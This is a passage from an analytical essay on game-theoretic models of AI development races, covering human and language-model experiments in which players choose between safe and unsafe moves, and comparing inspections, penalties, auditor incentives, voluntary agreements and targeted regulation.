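The similar behaviour at 60% and 90% is less surprising given what the players stood to gain. In a nine-round race, a player earns 9 units from the rounds, gains 1.4 for each of their own violations and loses 0.4 for each of their rival's. The table adds the prize and the risk for a player whose rival always plays Safe.

| Violations | Average earnings, maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
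|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| 1 | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| 2 | 109 | 97 | 89 |
| 5 | 110 | 77 | 58 |
| 9 | 109 | 49 | 12 |

As in the earlier example, a player can win the whole prize with a single violation, which carries a ninth of the maximum risk. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% therefore lowers average earnings with one violation only from 103 to 99, far above the 59 for perfect safety. Further violations reduce average earnings substantially at both levels. At a maximum of 10%, they barely reduce earnings, so a player has no reason to stop at one.

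Most rivals in the experiment were not fully safe. If a rival breaks the rules in a known number of rounds, up to seven of the nine, the best reply is to break them in exactly one more round than the rival, whether the maximum risk is 60% or 90%. When the maximum risk is 90% and the rival commits five violations, six violations earn 46 on average, five earn 32 and four earn 13. At 60%, the figures are 69, 43 and 13.

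The design rewarded staying just ahead of the rival at both risk levels, although players couldn't be sure of doing so because they didn't know the rival's total in advance or when the race would end. Similar behaviour in the two groups therefore doesn't show that people ignored the risk. Fear of falling behind also need not explain why players reacted to their rival's moves, because a player who only wanted to maximise earnings would react too.

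A better test of whether people respond to risk would make the best number of violations differ between the groups. One option is a formula that puts most of the danger on the first violation. At 90%, committing no violations would then be the best reply to a safe rival.

### Only winners face the risk

The rule that losers don't face the risk from their own safety violations matters a great deal against a rival who commits violations in every round. The table shows a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%. The last column shows what would happen if losers also faced that risk.

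| Strategy against a constant violator | Violations | Average earnings under the actual rule | If losers also faced their risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Conditionally safe | 8 | 16.6 | 3.3 |
| Always unsafe | 9 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

Against a constant violator, the conditionally safe player breaks the rules in eight rounds out of nine but finishes half a step behind. It keeps all 16.6 units because the risk of disaster doesn't apply to losers. A second constant violator would tie and face a 90% chance of losing everything. If the risk did apply to losers, the conditionally safe player would have an 80% chance of losing everything and would do worst of the three.

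The rule has the same effect as the payoffs in the original model by Han and colleagues, which left out a conditionally safe player's risk when that player loses. It suits a race in which the loser never releases anything, but not one in which developers sell or use their systems along the way. It is also the opposite of the shared catastrophe in Milinski's climate experiment or in the AGI race model described in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

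A high maximum risk therefore gives players in this experiment a reason either to break the rules less often or to break them often but make sure they come second. Only breaking the rules less often would make a real technology safer.

### A strategy missing from the model

To explain their results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies. Three come from the original model, and the fourth starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move. When imitation is strong, always unsafe is the most common strategy at a maximum risk of 10%, the fourth strategy is the most common at 60%, and conditionally safe is the most common at 90%. They report that at 90% the only equilibrium is for both players to be conditionally safe.

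The new strategy breaks the rules exactly once if its rival always plays Safe, so the model includes the most profitable reply to that rival. But it has no strategy that breaks the rules once against any rival, at a time the player chooses, and adding one undoes the safe equilibrium.

Suppose a player chooses Safe for four rounds, Unsafe in round five and Safe from then on. The rival is conditionally safe, and the maximum risk is 90%.

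1. There is a 20% chance that the race ends after round five. The player then wins by half a step before the rival can respond, and earns 87 on average after allowing for the risk.
2. Otherwise, the rival copies the violation in round six and the two players tie. The player then earns about 55 on average.
3. Weighting these by their chances gives 61.3, compared with 59 for staying conditionally safe.

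The gain from the violation is small but enough to make it worthwhile. Retaliation can't deter a violation in what may be the last round. Real developers may face a similar temptation just before a decisive release, when a rival has little time left to respond.

The model also fits the participants' behaviour only after a large adjustment. With strong imitation, it predicts that nearly all choices will be Unsafe at 10% and nearly none at 90%, whereas participants chose Unsafe 64% and 56% of the time. To get close to these figures, the researchers made imitation so weak that a player comparing two strategies would choose the one that earns 40 units more only 60% of the time. They also let players switch strategies at random fairly often. With this much noise, all four strategies persist in the model, so the fit is little evidence of which ones people were using.

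### What predicted the next choice

After the preregistered hypotheses failed, the researchers looked for patterns in how people reacted during the race. These analyses are exploratory, meaning they suggest hypotheses for a new experiment to test.

The rival's previous move was the strongest predictor in the main regressions. In the simplest regression that includes the race history, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by about 2.4. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either, that raises the chance of Unsafe from 50% to about 70%. People who opened with Unsafe also chose it more often later, but this link was weaker and only borderline significant once the regression included the rest of the history.

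The paper's title says that falling behind drives unsafe development, but the evidence is mixed. The effect of race position depended on what the players had just done. The figures below are sums of coefficients from the fullest regression.

| Moves in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step further ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −7% |
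| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

After both players had played Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the regression left out the player's first move. After an Unsafe choice, however, players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

The effect of a player's position in the race is also hard to separate from the player's habits. A player can only get ahead by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival, so people who are inclined to break the rules will tend to be in front and to keep breaking them. For the same reason, the finding that winners chose Unsafe more often than losers follows from the game's design.

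The paper is inconsistent about whether a player's own previous move predicted their next one. The main text reports almost no effect and says the previous move is not a robust predictor. The supplement, which contains the preregistered analysis, calls it the most robust predictor and says the main regression shows the same. The supplement's coefficient is −0.62, which means that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 46% lower after a round in which they had played Unsafe and their rival Safe than after one in which both had played Safe. In the same analysis, the effect of the rival's move is less than half as large as in the main regression and narrowly misses significance.

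The likely reason is that the supplement's analysis gives each pair its own baseline. Some pairs chose Unsafe a lot throughout, and in the main regression this can look like two players responding to each other. Removing each pair's general level leaves only how players varied from round to round, including any switching back and forth. Estimating a baseline from only about nine rounds can also produce a negative link by itself. Both analyses suggest that people tended to follow their rival, but the estimated strength of this effect differs. It is still unclear whether people repeat their own violations, which matters for any model in which one violation leads to the next.

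### Seven language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, ran the same race with language models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played ten races against a copy of itself at each level of maximum risk, and a separate program tracked progress, earnings and setbacks.

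A model can give a valid answer without understanding the game, so the researchers first ran a comprehension audit on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it worked out the current state of the race correctly in only 37% of cases, updated it correctly after a new round in 22%, and calculated expected earnings correctly in 17%. The audit shows that a model can recall the rules correctly but fail to track the state of the race, though not whether the seven models had this problem.

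Results by risk level are available for five of the models. The table shows the share of Unsafe choices, and the human figures start from round two.

| Maximum risk | People | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 57.7% | 12.3% | 83.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% | 70.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% |
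| 90% | 56.4% | 56.7% | 14.5% | 62.6% | 69.9% | 53.9% |

The Gemini models became much more careful as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models hardly reacted. Anthropic's models were fairly cautious overall. In the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time.

Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly every decision at a maximum risk of 10% and almost never at 90%. These choices match what earns two identical players the most. In a nine-round race at 10%, each player averages 61 if both always choose Unsafe and 59 if neither ever does. At 90%, the averages are 7 and 59. It is unclear from the choices alone whether the model worked this out.

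Each model raced against a copy of itself, so it is hard to tell whether it was reacting to its rival or to the risk. In a statistical analysis of Opus 5's choices, the rival's previous move accounted for 43% of the predictive weight, close to the 48% for people. Pham and colleagues point out that this result is misleading because both copies changed their moves with the risk level, so the rival's move only indicated which level they were playing at. Races between different models, or against a rival with a fixed script, would separate the two explanations.

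The researchers sorted the first five rounds of 760 players' races into eleven common patterns, though about 13% fit none of them. People showed all eleven patterns, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three, all mostly safe. But this compares 340 different people with 60 runs of one model, so we should expect more variety among the people. The more useful finding is that similar averages can hide different behaviour. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time in the first five rounds, close to the human 56%, but about half of its sequences matched none of the eleven patterns.

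### Larger groups

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, but only with the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's Unsafe rate showed the steady rise one might expect from the theory that extra rivals make safe behaviour harder to sustain.

These races did not test that theory cleanly, because the payoffs changed along with the number of players. The market stays the same size however many players share it. After paying for safety, two safe players earn 1 unit each per round, but four earn nothing and five lose 0.2 each. A change in behaviour could come from these payoffs rather than the number of rivals. The prompts also became longer, and there was no matching race with two players. A better test would increase the market with the size of the group, so that a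 safe player earned the same in every race.

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk, it chose Unsafe more often as a leader (63%) than in last place (50%). As in the human experiment, the higher rate among leaders may be because frequent violators end up in the lead.

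### Sensitivity to wording

For the AI models, the description of the executive made far more difference than position in the race. The six descriptions ranged from very cautious to very keen on risk. Switching from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, and by 82 points for Opus 5. Among people, the attitude to risk measured before the race had almost no correlation with Unsafe choices (−0.015). But the two results are not directly comparable, because the description works as an instruction and nobody told the human players how to feel about risk.

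Wording that should be irrelevant also affected Qwen's choices. In another test, the researchers presented the same game to Qwen through different stories and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories changed its behaviour by up to 34 percentage points compared with an abstract version of the game when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe. Qwen had failed the comprehension test for this version, so its choices were probably not a considered response to the incentives. The researchers also switched the letters in step with the repetitions, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the letters from other differences between runs.

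Helping a model with the arithmetic by including the immediate consequences of each choice in the prompt did not reduce its Unsafe choices. Their share rose from 52% to 61%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Average earnings stayed about the same.

A study of this kind could reach very different conclusions depending on the prompt its researchers chose. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that such experiments often lack the usual safeguards of machine learning, where researchers hold back some test data until the end. An experiment that is itself the evaluation has no separate test data to hold back. Fixing the prompts and the analysis in advance would help, as would reporting results for several wordings of the prompt. Pham and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory.

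### From players to developers

The people in the experiment played a single race for a few pounds. They knew the exact risk formula, could not talk to their rival and had no customers, regulators or safety staff to answer to. At a real developer, many people make such decisions over several years, without knowing the maximum risk. The experiment can show that a simple race is enough to make many people break the rules, but its figure of 56% can't be used to estimate how many tests a company would skip.

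The experiment also cannot show how much of this behaviour came from competition, because every participant had one rival and played for the same prize. Fernández Domingos and Han list this as a limitation, yet recommend that policy focus on reducing competitive pressure. To test that advice, they would need to compare these races with others that have a smaller prize or no rival.

The language models' choices resemble a company's decisions even less. Pham and colleagues warn that the labels Safe and Unsafe refer to moves in a game and do not measure how safe a model is in general. If a developer let AI agents decide which tests to run, the agents' behaviour would depend on their instructions and on what they knew about the system, and the race included neither.

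There is more direct evidence that people inside AI companies feel the pressure these models assume. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement on the speed of automated AI research. They wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. The signatories chose to take part, so they may not be typical of their colleagues. The statement also doesn't mention skipped safety tests, so it can't be used to set a model's violation rate.

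## Comparing inspections, penalties and agreements

To test a policy in a race model, a modeller changes one number, such as the chance of catching a violator, and recalculates the level of risk at which safe behaviour spreads. The modeller then works out how often developers would break the rules and how likely a disaster would be.

### Catching violators in a long race

In the full model by Han and colleagues, a developer that breaks the rules in a round has a probability d of being found out. Users then reject its product, so it earns nothing in that round. With the usual values (a market worth 4, a safety cost of 1 and a speed advantage of 1.5), the payoffs per round before any disaster are:

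| Own choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 + 2.4d |
| Unsafe | 2.4 × (1 − d) | 2 × (1 − d²) |

Detection helps a safe developer as well as hurting the violator, because the safe developer gets the whole market when users reject its rival. In a long race, where the prize hardly matters, always-safe behaviour spreads when

1 + (0.6 + 2.4d) > (1 − p_r) × [2.4 × (1 − d) + 2 × (1 − d²)]

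Without detection, this requires a maximum risk above 64%. With 50% detection, the condition becomes 2.8 > 2.7 × (1 − p_r), which holds even when violations are harmless, because the threshold for p_r falls to −4%. A safe developer now averages 1.8 against a violator, more than the 1 it earns against another safe developer.

The threshold shows which behaviour has the advantage, but not how common violations are. Suppose 100 developers are either always safe or always unsafe, copy each other as before (with β at 0.1) and rarely experiment. The population then spends almost all its time entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The ratio of safe to unsafe time is e^(0.1 × D), where

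D = 49 × (safe against safe) + 50 × (safe against unsafe) − 50 × (unsafe against safe) − 49 × (unsafe against unsafe)

The unsafe payoffs in this formula include the risk of disaster. The next table uses a maximum risk of 60%. The violation share in the table is an average over time. Multiplying it by 60% gives each developer's average probability of disaster.

| Detection per round | Long race: safety spreads above | Violation share | Disaster probability | Short race: safety spreads above |
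|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 69% | 42% | 77.5% |
| 10% | 56% | 29% | 17% | 77.4% |
| 25% | 40% | 3% | 2% | 77.2% |
| 50% | Any risk | About 0 | About 0 | 76.8% |

Modest inspections have a large effect here because 60% is already close to the 64% threshold. The result also depends on catching violators before they earn anything from the round. An inspector who finds a skipped test a year later would have much less effect.

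Conditionally safe developers respond less strongly. If they face the same disaster risk as other violators, a 50% detection rate lowers their threshold from 50% to 33%.

### Why the same inspections fail in a short race

In the last column of the table, detection makes almost no difference. The short race lasts 100 rounds and has a prize of 10,000, so a violator that beats a safe rival averages 150 per round from the prize and at most 2.4 from the market. Detection removes only the market income. Even if inspectors caught every violation, the threshold would fall only to 76%, and developers would still break the rules almost all the time at a maximum risk of 60%.

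Longer penalties of the same kind don't help. Han and colleagues also considered a penalty in which violators lose their market income for many rounds after being caught. In a long race this has the same effect as certain detection, but in a short race it changes nothing because the violator still wins the prize.

A penalty that put the prize at risk would work much better. Suppose one detected violation disqualifies a developer, and nobody receives its share of the prize. An always-unsafe developer needs about 67 rounds to finish, so even a 1% chance of detection per round gives a 49% chance of disqualification. The threshold then falls from 78% to about 56%. In a short race, a regulator may therefore gain more from the power to delay or block a release than from doubling the number of inspections.

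### Paying auditors to look

These calculations take the detection rate as given, but good inspections cost money. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies a proposal called regulatory markets, in which governments set safety targets and AI companies must hire private auditors to check that they meet them. In the paper's model, a good auditor catches 60% of violators and a poor one catches none, but good auditing costs an extra 1 unit per company. Companies can see which kind of auditor they have before deciding whether to follow the rules.

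A government could pay auditors a bounty for each violator they catch. It could instead use what Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives, which pay every auditor unless it misses a violation. The table shows an auditor's net earnings under each scheme when the payment is 1.2.

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Vigilant, good auditor | Vigilant, poor auditor |
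|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Safe only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

With bounties, a good auditor that deters every violation has nobody to catch and loses money. Auditors then stop investing in good auditing, and companies go back to breaking the rules. The example makes bounties look slightly worse than they need to, because its bounty of 1.2 doesn't cover the cost of good auditing even when every company is unsafe. A bounty above 1.67 would cover it, but auditors would still lose this income once companies started to comply.

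Vigilant incentives reward good auditing when companies respond to it. They do not remove complacency, because if companies are always safe, a poor auditor collects the same payment as a good one without the cost of auditing well. They also require the government to discover violations that auditors missed, so it needs its own inspectors.

Detection works in this short race because auditors slow a caught violator to half the speed of a safe developer, so the violator may lose the prize. Bova and colleagues found that a detection rate of about 60% best matched the companies' behaviour to what was good for them as a group. They admit it is unclear what rate real auditors would achieve or whether a government could adjust it.

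Recent work examines who else might monitor AI developers. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users repeatedly choose how closely to monitor developers, and trusting a developer means monitoring it less. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can investigate developers, a form of "soft" regulation. It builds on an earlier finding by the same group that safe development required users to trust developers only when regulators were effective. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) has language models play users, developers and regulators, and compares games in which users know the regulators' reputation with games in which they do not. In a race model, all of these factors would affect the detection rate, which would then depend on how closely users and commentators monitor developers.

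### Sanctions and rewards between developers

Developers can also enforce the rules on one another. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, added a punishing strategy to the short race. A punisher always follows the rules, but if its rival breaks them, it slows the rival down and loses some of its own speed in doing so. It might do this by reporting the rival to the authorities or refusing to share knowledge with it.

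Suppose punishment costs the punisher as much speed as it takes from the violator. Punishers then have the advantage over violators when

p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r)

Here W is the number of rounds a safe developer needs to finish, and r is the number the punished violator needs. (The paper prints 2Wr by mistake, but the line before it gives 2W/r.) With no slowdown, the threshold is the usual 78%. If punishment lowers both speeds by 1, the violator needs 198 rounds instead of 67, and the threshold falls to 60%. If it lowers them by 1.5 or more, neither developer ever finishes, and the threshold is 33%.

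A slowdown of 1 also brings the punisher to a complete stop, because a safe developer's normal speed is 1. Punishing can still be worthwhile, since a safe developer facing a violator has already lost the prize and has only its small market income to give up. However, a real company that stopped work to obstruct one competitor would probably fall behind its other competitors, which can't happen in a race between two developers.

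The same model can include rewards, where safe developers help other safe developers move faster. Han and colleagues tested both incentives at a maximum risk of 75%, with each incentive slowing the developer that used it by 1 unit and changing the recipient's speed by 1 unit. They found unsafe behaviour 34% of the time with punishment and 90% with rewards. These simulations used weaker imitation (β = 0.01), and at that value the formula used for inspections gives about 96% without either incentive. Rewards have little effect because always-safe developers accept help without giving any, so the developers that give it die out.

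Rewards can reduce unsafe behaviour more than punishment when they are large and efficient. If either incentive slows the developer using it by 1.5 units and changes the other developer's speed by 3, unsafe behaviour falls to 16% with rewards and 26% with punishment. But two developers that reward each other then move at 2.5 times their normal speed, faster than a violator, and it is hard to see how competitors could help each other that much.

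### Agreements made before the race

A conditionally safe developer loses a short race because it learns about its rival's first violation too late. Developers can instead agree to follow the rules before the race begins. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model pairs of developers that can promise to follow the rules in every round, with the promise binding only if both make it. If a developer promises and then breaks the rules, its rival or an outside institution can slow it down, but a developer that never promised faces no penalty for breaking them.

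Developers now have five strategies:

- promise, and follow the rules if the rival promises too
- do the same, but also punish a rival that breaks its promise
- promise, and break the rules anyway
- refuse to promise, and break the rules
- refuse to promise, but follow the rules

Developers that keep their promises still break the rules against a rival that refuses to promise, so that rival cannot exploit them. In the 100-round race, two developers that keep their promises average 51 per round. When one of them meets a developer that refuses, both break the rules and average 77 × (1 − p_r), the same as two refusers. Ignoring the small cost of making an agreement, promising therefore earns more than refusing when p_r is above 34%. Developers as a group also do better by following the rules above that threshold.

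Sanctions are still needed against developers that promise to be safe and then cheat. Without them, a developer that keeps its promise to a cheat does no better than one that always follows the rules against a violator, so honest promises would spread only when the risk of disaster is above about 78%. Han and colleagues found that cheats appear when punishment is inefficient. When it is effective, open violators dominate at low risk, developers that promise and punish at intermediate risk, and developers that follow the rules without promising at high risk.

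Getting companies to sign an agreement may be a separate problem from getting them to keep it. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) models an institution that divides a fixed budget between rewarding players for joining an agreement and rewarding or punishing what they do afterwards. The White House Accord has signatories but no penalties, so in this model it would offer little protection against cheats.

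Bova and colleagues point out that agreements between developers also don't cover harm to outsiders. If a disaster harms outsiders as much as it harms the violator, safe development is better for society once the maximum risk exceeds 17%. But developers have no reason to promise it until the maximum risk reaches 34%, so between those figures only an outside rule would help.

### Choosing which developers to regulate

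The models so far assume that every developer is equally likely to race every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* uses networks in which developers race and copy only their neighbours. The results hardly change on a grid, where each developer has four neighbours, but they change considerably in networks where a few hubs have many links and most developers have few. In these hub networks, violations in the short race become much less common in the dilemma zone between the two thresholds.

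A hub earns money from many races, so its total earnings are high and its neighbours tend to copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of links, the results were roughly the same as without hubs. The benefit therefore depends on small developers copying big ones because big ones earn more, even if most of those earnings come from their size.

They then made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected, or hubs. In a short race with a maximum risk of 50%, converting the hubs sharply reduced violations among the others. At a maximum risk of 10%, where developers as a group gain from violations, the decline was more gradual. In a long race, converting only the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, made everyone safe in most simulations.

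The simulations behind the long-race result set detection at 60%. At that level, safe behaviour already has the advantage at any maximum risk when all developers are equally connected. Strict inspections may therefore have made it easy for the hub to shift the population towards safe behaviour. Applying strict rules to the largest companies first is still a reasonable idea, but this model can't show how few companies would be enough.

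### The objection that penalties go too far

Several of these policies also stop violations that would benefit developers as a group. In a short race with a maximum risk of 25%, developers average 58 per round if they all break the rules and 51 if they all follow them. Han and colleagues found that safe behaviour can spread even in such a race if punishment greatly harms the punished developer and barely harms the punisher. In a long race with a maximum risk of 20%, a 50% chance of detection leads developers to comply and earn 1 each per round, although they would average 1.6 if there were no inspections and they all broke the rules.

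Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. In The Conversation, they warn that heavy-handed rules could delay benefits such as better cancer diagnosis, and that regulating long races could work against society's interests. Regulators must often act before they know how risky a technology is. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when the risk is unclear, because in their simulations rewards did not suppress violations when the risk was low. They also favour voluntary agreements, which leave developers free to take risks openly.

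The objection depends on counting only the developers' earnings. The advantage of breaking the rules disappears if outsiders lose 35% as much as the violators in a disaster in the short-race example, or 1.5 times as much in the long-race example. Losses on that scale are easy to imagine for a system that could disrupt a power grid or a hospital.

If the prize can be won only once, total earnings matter more than earnings per round. In that case, developers in the short-race example do better by complying, earning 5,100 each instead of about 3,850.

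Bova and colleagues accept much of this reply. For illustration, they suppose that large language models carry a maximum risk of around 50% and that violators move about four times as fast. That risk is below the dilemma zone, which runs from 75% to 92%, so regulation would mostly slow down risk-taking that benefits the industry. But if outsiders lose as much as the violator, the zone starts at 38% and includes the 50% risk. When Bova and colleagues added harm to outsiders worth 20% of society's benefit from getting AI sooner, their regulatory market improved welfare much more. If the harm is large enough, they say, over-regulation stops being an important concern.

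Requiring safety can be the better choice even when a regulator is unsure of the risk. Suppose the regulator of a long race thinks the maximum risk is equally likely to be 10% or 60%. Average earnings fall in a straight line as the risk rises, so the regulator can compare the average risk, 35%, with the threshold at which safety becomes better. That threshold is 50% if the regulator counts only developers, and 25% if it also counts outsiders who lose as much as the violator. A regulator that counts outsiders should therefore require safety, even though there is an even chance that the rules will prove unnecessary.

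The objection is still good where rules delay a valuable product and prevent little harm. But changing such a rule is better than enforcing it weakly, because weak enforcement gives an advantage to developers willing to break it. The 2026 experiments by Fernández Domingos and Han and by Pham and colleagues can't resolve this question, because they kept the risk private and had no inspections or sanctions.

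### Fewer violations or less harm from each

The policies above mainly reduce the number of violations, but other policies reduce the harm that each violation can do. For example, a developer might isolate a model from the internet during tests or release it to a small group of users first. In the formulas, these measures lower p_r or q, the chance of disaster from each violation.

Under the compounding rule, reducing the number of violations and reducing the danger of each can lower risk by similar amounts. If ten violations at 8.8% each carry a combined risk of 60%, halving their number lowers it to 37%, and halving the danger of each lowers it to 36%. Reducing danger also helps when compliance isn't perfectly safe. With a 1% risk in each compliant round, a fully compliant developer runs a 10% risk over ten rounds. Inspections can't lower this risk, but isolation that halved the risk in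 every round would cut it to 5%.

However, making violations less dangerous can encourage more of them. In the short race, developers nearly always follow the rules when the maximum risk is 90%, so disasters are rare. If better isolation lowers the maximum to 60%, developers lose their main reason to be careful. Nearly all of them then break the rules, and each runs a 60% risk.

This reversal is likely only if the measure protects the developer itself. Backup power for hospitals would protect outsiders from an AI failure without reducing what the developer stands to lose, so it wouldn't weaken the developer's incentive to comply. A measure that does protect developers is safer when combined with a penalty that doesn't depend on a disaster, such as disqualification after a skipped test.

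Inspectors who can prevent only a few violations should also consider which ones to prevent. Suppose the hazard from a skipped test rises by 0.1 percentage points each round, as in the earlier version of the invented log. Preventing developer C's first four violations would remove 0.01 from the cumulative hazard, while preventing B's last four would remove 0.074, more than seven times as much.
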